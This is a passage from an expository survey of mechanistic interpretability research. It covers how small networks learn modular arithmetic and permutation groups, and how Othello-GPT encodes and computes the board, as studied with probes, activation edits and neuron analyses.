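They derive the disc from the phases of the waves. If a neuron shifts its wave in a and its wave in b by the same phase φ, then

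cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

Whatever its phase, such a neuron depends on a and b only through two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons preserve the positions of a and b separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side. Flattening a torus in the right direction gives the disc, so they see the two shapes as versions of one solution. Across hundreds of trained networks, the distribution of phases was almost the same with fixed attention as with ordinary attention.

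Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice, which seems too strong. Nanda and colleagues found that two of their network's four attention heads multiply waves in a by waves in b, and a disc contains no such products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained on 90% of the pairs, while Nanda and colleagues used 30%. And a shared disc in the hidden layer doesn't explain why the two published types differ so much on Zhong and colleagues' diagnostics. The disc does rule out the idea that attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP starts, at least for the published Clock network.

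Part of the disagreement is about how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to measure this without first describing either procedure in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They create variants of a network that use the same procedure by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then test whether another network's activations are about as similar to the original's as the variants' are. They tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, using six handwritten procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting procedures had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the procedures that look for duplicates. A measure like this could show that Clock and Pizza are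 partly the same.

### Permutations as matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order can affect the result.

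A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For permutations of three objects, the matrix with rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1) can represent the swap of the first two, because it swaps the first two entries of a list. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here it counts the objects that stay in place, so it is 1 for the swap and 3 if nothing moves. Some representations can be broken down into smaller ones, and those that cannot are called irreducible.

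Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace of

matrix of a × matrix of b × matrix of the inverse of c

If c is correct, its inverse undoes the combined rearrangement, so nothing moves and the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

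They tested this on a network without attention, trained on S₅. The traces for two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its 120 logits. The sign representation is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, while the standard representation represents each rearrangement as a 4×4 matrix. The embedding tables also consisted almost entirely of entries from these matrices. Networks with other random seeds learned different sets of representations, in different orders, which is why Chughtai and colleagues favour weak universality.

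Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same architecture on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They think the networks use cosets. Take the six orderings of the letters A, B and C and group them by where C is:

- C last: ABC, BAC
- C in the middle: ACB, BCA
- C first: CAB, CBA

The rearrangements that leave C in place form a smaller group, called a subgroup, and the three sets are its cosets. A subgroup has both left and right cosets, and grouping the orderings by their last letter gives the other kind.

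Two neurons can check whether doing two rearrangements in a row moves an object from place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place m to place 5, so the object ends up in place 5 exactly when k = m. One neuron can assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of k, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of m, then add the two numbers for the given k and m. The sum is zero if k = m. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the scores of all rearrangements that move an object from place 1 to place 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with all signs reversed is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending places, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

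The two theories are hard to distinguish by looking at the outputs. With 5×5 matrices like the ones above, the trace is the number of objects that c and the correct answer put in the same place. A network that checks cosets and counts the matches gets the same number without multiplying any matrices.

Stander and colleagues therefore looked for evidence inside 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on permutations of six objects. Most neurons had a nearly constant value on each coset of some subgroup, which the matrix theory doesn't predict. The output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons that shared only a type of subgroup and, often, a representation. They found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation.

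They also reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100%, as expected if the network relies on whether the contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both positive and negative sums, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

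### Reconciling the two theories

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but missed how the neurons fit together. In the standard representation of S₅, the matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object, and every matrix rearranges these vectors. A neuron computes how far one of the vectors points in a fixed direction after the matrix moves it. This quantity is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and can take only five values, one per coset, as Stander and colleagues observed.

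A complete circuit has one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and all the neurons measure along the same direction. S₅ has another representation with 4×4 matrices, but networks learn it much less often than the standard one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Circuit size explains the difference. The smallest set of suitable vectors for this other representation has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons.

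Wu and colleagues tested the theories by trying to use them to prove that the networks give correct answers. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which used it on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is greater than the limit, the real network must be right. As with Yip and colleagues' error limits, the proof supports the explanation only if it takes less work than checking all 14,400 pairs.

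Wu and colleagues ran three such programs on 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation alone | 0% | not given here |

The 50.4% figure averages two very different groups. For about half the networks the proof guaranteed close to 100% accuracy, and for the other half it guaranteed nothing. Many of the failures were networks that don't fit the explanation, because their neurons measure along different directions or some of the 25 pairs are missing. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.7%. So even for this small task, the best explanation covers roughly half of the trained networks.

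A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, and Wu and colleagues say they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the coset explanation into a proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, results consistent with it were not strong evidence for it.

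Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used only the multiplication table of S₅ to predict, before training, which patterns the embeddings would end up using. There are 120 possible independent patterns, and the smallest sufficient sets contain 16, all from one representation with 4×4 matrices. When they restricted the embeddings and output weights to such a set from the start, the median network reached 95% test accuracy after 150 steps instead of 64,050. When they allowed only the sign representation, accuracy over all pairs could not exceed 1 in 60, because knowing whether the answer is even or odd still leaves 60 candidates. Unrestricted networks ended up with a median of 90.5% of their embeddings (by squared size) in one of the predicted sets, compared with about 13% at random initialisation.

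The calculation cannot predict which of the two representations with 4×4 matrices a network will learn. This again supports weak universality, and here the options are known in advance. The calculation also doesn't show whether a network uses matrices or cosets, because a neuron that follows one of Wu and colleagues' vectors uses the same 16 patterns.

### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime are as tidy as those trained on addition. According to Nguyen, two papers from 2024, by Doshi and colleagues and by Furuta and colleagues, reported that the multiplication networks use all frequencies, not just a few. Nguyen argues that these analyses put the numbers in the wrong order.

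Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The logarithms of 4 and 5 add up to 9, and subtracting 6 gives 3, because the powers repeat every six steps. The number whose logarithm is 3 is 6, which matches 4 × 5 = 20, or 6 modulo 7. A network could therefore multiply by placing each number on a clock according to its logarithm and then using the algorithm for addition.

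To an analyst who doesn't know this, the data will look disordered. When the numbers are listed in order of their logarithms, one full wave has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. In the usual order, from 1 to 6, the same values become 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1. A Fourier transform shows one frequency in the first list and all three available frequencies in the second. Whether the data look simple therefore depends on the basis, which is the set of patterns that the analyst uses to break them down.

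Nguyen trained the same transformer as Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero, and analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates.

| | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

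Networks for ten primes between 59 and 113 also had four to seven key frequencies when the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm. For 113, about 80% of random seeds gave this result, and Nguyen doesn't say what the other networks do. Nguyen measured the frequencies but reports no ablations to show that the networks depend on them. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues had already found discrete logarithms in the weights of a solution they derived mathematically.

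Both columns of the table describe the same weights, so whether a mechanism looks clean depends on the analyst's choice of basis as well as on the network. A messy spectrum is therefore weak evidence that no simple mechanism exists. Someone who tries enough orderings will eventually find one that looks tidy by chance, but that is unlikely here because the task determined the ordering before anyone looked at the weights, and choosing a different base for the logarithms only renames the frequencies.

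No single ordering of this kind works for a composite modulus, because some numbers have no inverse. Modulo 6, multiplying by 2 turns both 1 and 4 into 2, so nothing can undo it. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that networks divide the numbers into classes according to their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6 the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. Within {2, 4}, the number 4 behaves like 1, since 4 × 2 = 8, which is 2, and 4 × 4 = 16, which is 4. Each class is then a small group with its own inverses and its own waves. (This works for moduli that aren't divisible by any square above 1.)

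Chen and colleagues studied a transformer trained to multiply modulo 165, which has eight such classes. In separate analyses of the five largest, between four and eight frequencies accounted for at least 94% of the strength of the embeddings. These were a small share of the 79 frequencies available in the largest class, but four of the seven available in the smallest of the five. One attention head followed the boundaries between classes, and the other three varied within them. For the combinations of classes they report, scores calculated from the local inverses explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance in the logits. The fit was worst for products of two invertible numbers, the case closest to the groups researchers had already studied. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may also use mechanisms their theory leaves out, and they describe their evidence as only correlational.

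## The board inside an Othello move predictor

In the arithmetic and permutation tasks, the input contains the two things the network has to combine. A list of Othello moves is less helpful, because discs can change colour after players place them and the list doesn't record these changes.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4 in the games discussed here. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken straight line, in any direction, between itself and another disc of its own colour. All trapped discs then change colour.

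Suppose Black, who always moves first, plays C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C6, D5 lies on the diagonal between white discs on C6 and E4, and it turns white again. D5 has now changed colour twice, although the move list, "C5, C6", doesn't include it.

A player who has no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

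### Legal moves from move lists alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next move. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. The embeddings start out random, so nothing in the input indicates that there is a board or that C5 is next to D5.

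The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

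Checking only whether the top prediction is legal is a lenient test, since the network also assigns probability to every other move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability of all illegal moves and found that the total rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small networks with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

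| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for the possibility that a powerful enough probe might work out the board from the moves by itself. The untrained network's activations still carry some information about the moves, so such a probe should do about as well on them as on the trained network's. But the probe's error rate on the untrained network was 25.4%.

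The linear probes improved little with training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

To find out whether the network uses this information, they edited it. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported a black disc there:

new x = x − α · (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x)

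Ordinary training works the same way but adjusts weights instead of activations. Li and colleagues edited the vector at the latest move, starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit after each later layer. A single edit tended to fade because later layers also drew on earlier, unedited activations.

They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if its predictions had stayed the same.

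Another 1,000 edits produced positions that no legal game can reach, such as those with an isolated disc, which is impossible because every new disc has to touch an opposing one. Predictions after these edits averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 for unchanged predictions. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for these positions, since they never occurred in training. The result makes more sense if later layers read the states of individual squares and apply something like the rules of Othello to them.

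Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Predictions from the network trained on championship games depended on many other squares too, which is plausible because experts choose moves for strategic reasons. The maps can miss squares when a move traps discs along two lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal.

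### Why the encoding looked nonlinear

The network encodes the board linearly, representing each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Nanda first reported this in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), tested it on Li and colleagues' trained network. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%.

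Under this encoding, a disc's label can change even when its colour doesn't. After Black plays C5, it is White's turn, so the disc on C5 is "theirs". After White replies with C6, the same black disc is "mine".

To see why this defeated the earlier linear probes, let m be +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opposing one. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = m · t

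with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe's score is w₁m + w₂t + b. There are two ways for a disc to be black: m and t are both +1 or both −1. The probe's scores for these two cases add up to 2b. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2b, so the probe can't give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one.

A nonlinear probe needs only two neurons to translate "mine" and "theirs" into black and white. ReLU(m + t − 1) is positive only when m and t are both +1, and ReLU(−m − t − 1) is positive only when both are −1. The nonlinear probes could therefore do this translation, and the nonlinearity Li and colleagues found came from it.

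A black/white probe could be fairly accurate without any information about colour. If about 46% of squares are empty, a probe that identifies all of them and guesses the colour of the rest at random is right 73% of the time, close to the linear probes' accuracy.

The rules are the same for both players and the network predicts moves for both, so the mine/theirs encoding lets it apply one rule for legal moves on every turn. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions". Nguyen's multiplication networks posed a similar problem, because their frequencies looked disordered until Nguyen listed the numbers by discrete logarithm.

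The linear encoding also makes editing much simpler. In place of repeated gradient steps, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for the desired label to the residual stream at each layer:

new x = x + α · (direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at that square)

| Average errors per position | No edit | Gradient steps | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
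| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

To use this encoding, the network must determine whose turn it is. Counting moves is usually enough, but it can fail after a player passes, because the other player then moves twice in a row. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and found a direction that encoded whose turn it was. In one example, Baldwin reversed this direction after the first layer. Over the next few layers, the encoded board changed to the other player's perspective, with some mistakes, and the network predicted that player's legal moves along with two illegal ones.

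Baldwin could often flip a disc by editing just one layer, but the edits sometimes had side effects. In one position, an attempt to flip the disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the encoded board. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one the edit had produced. Either the network doesn't store the two squares independently, or the probe for A1 had learned to rely partly on B2.

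The model is unlikely to hold a second linear copy of the board that these probes miss, at least at the middle layer tested in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Linear probes read the board after that layer with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the directions those probes used and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels. The test can't rule out a nonlinear copy.

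### How much of the board is easy to predict

It is hard to know what to make of an accuracy of 74% or 99% without knowing how well a probe could do if the network had learned very little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple summary of the input, without using the network. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and calculates how much of it the probe recovers:

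share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on three increasingly detailed summaries, none of which include flips.

| Summary given to the classifier | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also the latest four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
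| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The last summary describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. A classifier that uses it gets about 80% of squares right, mostly because empty squares are easy. On occupied squares its accuracy is only about 64%.

Garg's linear black/white probe scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80. It recovered (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −30% of the headroom, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92%. Almost all of its accuracy above the floor depends on flips, because the summary already includes everything about placement.

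A classifier that ignores flips is a stricter baseline than Li and colleagues' control, an untrained network. Probes on that network were right about 75% of the time at best, so a probe could beat the control and still do worse than the classifier.

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. This probably understates what the network encodes, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be roughly 90% of the headroom if their games had the same floor. These percentages of headroom also depend on the choice of summary, since a classifier that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor and lower them all.

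Baldwin ran into the same problem with an invented feature, a preference for one corner. In a new set of training games, both players chose the move closest to a particular corner 80% of the time. Probes on a network trained on these games identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy. But probes on a network trained only on ordinary random games reached 93%, because discs pile up near the preferred corner and the preference can be inferred from the board. When Baldwin tried to edit the preference, the top prediction sometimes changed, but the network still favoured moves near the original corner, and no edit fully reversed the preference.

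### Boards that probes can read but edits can't change

A probe may accurately recover the board from a layer where editing the board representation has no effect on the predicted moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks of various sizes and compared probe accuracy with the effect of edits at each layer.

They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and gave the network the game with B played. They then edited the network's activations so that the encoded board matched the one after A. If the network relies on the encoded board, its output should resemble its usual output after A. They averaged this similarity over 50 games.

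In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no noticeable effect, although linear mine/theirs probes were 99.5% accurate there. Earlier layers may already have used the board to work out the legal moves, leaving too little computation for a changed board to alter the prediction. Li and colleagues gave the same explanation for why editing only the deepest layers failed.

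Baldwin's most drastic edit gave a similar result. Baldwin used the probe to construct a complete activation vector for a board from another game, then overwrote the whole residual stream at the latest move with it. The network still separated the new board's legal moves from illegal ones fairly well. Across about 28,000 replacements, those made after layers 4 and 5 gave the lowest errors, although probe accuracy peaked at layer 6. Replacements in early layers partly reverted to the original board, while those in late layers removed results that the network needed to choose its moves. The success of replacements in the middle layers suggests that the vector at the latest move contains little there, besides the board state, that is essential for predicting legal moves.

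Hazineh and colleagues' smallest network had one layer and one attention head, yet about 95% of its predictions were legal. Linear probes on one-layer networks got roughly 91% of squares right, or all but about six per board, well above the 81% that Garg's classifier reached without flips. Edits had no effect in one-layer networks, so Hazineh and colleagues concluded that these networks don't use the board to choose moves. This is weak evidence, because only the unembedding comes after the single layer, and no later layer can respond to the edit. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did.

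The edits also became less effective late in the game, and Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may then rely on simpler patterns. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this, since from about move 30 on, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. The trend held when they required only 90% of the board, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. But their edits still worked after move 30, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The internal board therefore still affects late-game predictions, even if the network also has shortcuts.

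### Shared structure in the 192 directions

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares. The probe's design doesn't connect the direction for "mine on C5" with the one for "mine on C6" or "theirs on C5". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether a smaller set of parts could generate all 192.

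Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label. It also learns a linear map that turns the network's 512 activations into a matrix B. The score for a label on a square is

score = rᵀ B f

This is a tensor product representation, an older proposal for how a network could store which item fills which role. Here the squares are the roles and the labels are the items. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, the probe was about 99% accurate. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe.

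The reduction in parameters is smaller than it looks, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so an ordinary probe needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters. Lee and colleagues also compared their probe with a linear probe compressed by truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method. With the same number of parameters, the compressed probe was only 85% accurate. This comparison favours their probe, because they trained it to classify squares at its reduced size, whereas the compression only approximates the finished linear probe.

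The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that are adjacent on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. This could have come from the games, since neighbouring squares often have related contents. To check, Lee and colleagues encoded the same boards with random vectors in place of Othello-GPT's activations and trained the same type of probe. Distance then explained 24% of the variance, so the games and the probe's design account for only part of the pattern. Overlap between the vectors of neighbouring squares may also be why Baldwin's edit to A1 affected B2.

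Editing with the new probe gave almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. They tried many combinations of strengths for every test position, so this is probably a best case. Ordinary linear probes did about as well. The new probe shows that the directions can be built from shared parts, but Lee and colleagues decided in advance that those parts would be squares and labels. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products.

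### Seven other language models

The results so far come from networks with much the same design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The largest have about seven billion weights. They tested each model with and without earlier training on language.

After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on language generally didn't help, and with 20,000 random games it increased the single-move error rate for six of the seven models. So learning legal moves from lists of moves doesn't depend on the details of Othello-GPT.

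Yuan and Søgaard also say that the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they interpret as identifying the right positions on a board without supervision. The method learns a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, without using a board or information about which activations come from the same moves. The score is the average cosine similarity after mapping, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. For the pairs of models they list, it ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%.

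Two models could get a high similarity score because their activations are arranged similarly, even if neither represents the board. The unembedding converts final-layer activations directly into move scores, so models that predict similar moves are likely to have similar activations there. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2%, but at that stage both still made illegal predictions about a third of the time.

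## How Othello-GPT computes the board and where it breaks the rules

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to predict moves, but they don't explain how it computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that it does both with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They call this their best guess, because the network might also contain a single compact algorithm that they missed.

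### Working out who owns a disc

The best-documented rule concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, four squares in a line from the edge of the board. An accompanying note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from a position in which a player has just taken A4. After layer 0, the first of eight, a probe gave "mine" (the player about to move) and "theirs" (the player who took A4) about equal probability for the disc on C4. After layer 1 it gave "theirs", which was correct. Neuron 421 in layer 1 supplied about 37% of this change, and about 60% of that neuron's activation came from the signal that the latest move was A4. The rule "if the latest move is A4, mark the next three squares in the line as theirs" therefore accounts for 20–25% of the change.

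The simple rule is often wrong, since a disc on A4 may trap discs along a different line. In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 did not become "theirs" when a player took A4. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the squares held a disc that still belonged to the player about to move. Neuron 421 fired in these games and pushed the encoded board in the wrong direction, but later layers corrected the error by layer 4 at the latest.

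The note also traces how neuron 421 stays inactive when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about earlier moves on B4 to the current position. If neither player has moved there, neuron 377 in layer 0 fires and inhibits neuron 421.

Computing whether a square is empty is much easier, because it depends only on whether the square appears in the move list. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the embedding marks the square just played, and some attention heads in layer 0 pass this information to later positions.

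Lin and colleagues found that neuron 421 doesn't apply its rule to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and they conjecture that the network has many similar neurons. They also observed that the encoded contents of squares often change back and forth between layers, as would happen if the network combined rules that are usually right and correct one another's errors. Still, one carefully traced neuron is weak evidence for how the network computes the whole board.

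Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested a larger family of rules and could not confirm them. Each rule specified a disc at the far end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip in between. Maar looked for neurons that were more active when a rule applied, then set all other neurons to their average activations and checked whether the right discs still flipped on the encoded board. The result was no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where the test left many neurons untouched. Maar calls this mild evidence against the heuristics account and notes that the code may contain a bug. The test could also fail simply because the list of neurons for a rule was incomplete.

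Maar found a procedure in the attention layers that works in much the same way for every square. Most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, with weights that barely depend on the game and tend to be lower for older moves. Maar proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, giving most weight to positions where the disc had just flipped. In one game, the early layers encoded D3 as "theirs" at position 19, but attention changed it to "mine", possibly because the disc had flipped at position 16. When Maar reduced the heads' input to the average activation and the directions for ownership and flips, their output still agreed with the original on 81.8% of occupied squares. Different heads cover different regions of the board, but copying is a general procedure, so the early layers probably aren't just a collection of local rules.

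### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The evidence for local rules is better in the later layers, which turn the board into legal moves. Counting every combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs, there are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that recognise groups of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 is high only if a neuron fires in nearly all the positions it should and in hardly any others.)

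Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage was 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and with neurons that serve several moves included. The total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so the network probably covers a slightly larger share of the patterns for playable squares.

Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In layer 7, removing one raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that the layer 7 neurons even out the probabilities, since all legal moves are equally likely in the random training games.

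In a broader search, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a flow chart, and these predicted the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). The remaining neurons may still follow rules, because four questions are too few to describe a long line of discs.

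When the researchers replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of the trees fitted to them, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average values, made its predictions much less accurate, especially in layers 5 and 6. To test whether neurons were specific to a pattern, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, then removed the neurons that the trees linked to one of them.

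| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The contrast was sharper for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the figures in the last row become 7.7% and 0.76%. So the trees pick out neurons that matter for particular patterns. But in about 70% of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising it.

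### Why local rules may suit a transformer

Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a simple Othello program would. To know which discs a move flips, it must know who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips, and a game can have 60 moves. The network has only eight layers, and each layer can read only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. As a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out, if the network finishes the board at some layer, that layer can't use the finished boards from earlier moves, because those only become available at the next layer. Anything it uses from earlier positions must therefore be only partly worked out. Applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors may be close to the best it can do.

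The comment also points out that a program can find legal moves by applying the same check to each square in turn, while a transformer has to check all the squares in a single pass and needs separate neurons for each. Even a tidy algorithm would therefore look like a long list of local rules once it was laid out in parallel. All 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence in the rules of Othello. A neuron that recognises some of them exactly is local, but it isn't unreliable in the way neuron 421 is.

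This informal argument doesn't prove that no compact algorithm would fit. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, cite a theoretical result that transformers with few layers can represent any system with finitely many states. Othello is such a system, but the result doesn't imply that 25 million weights are enough.

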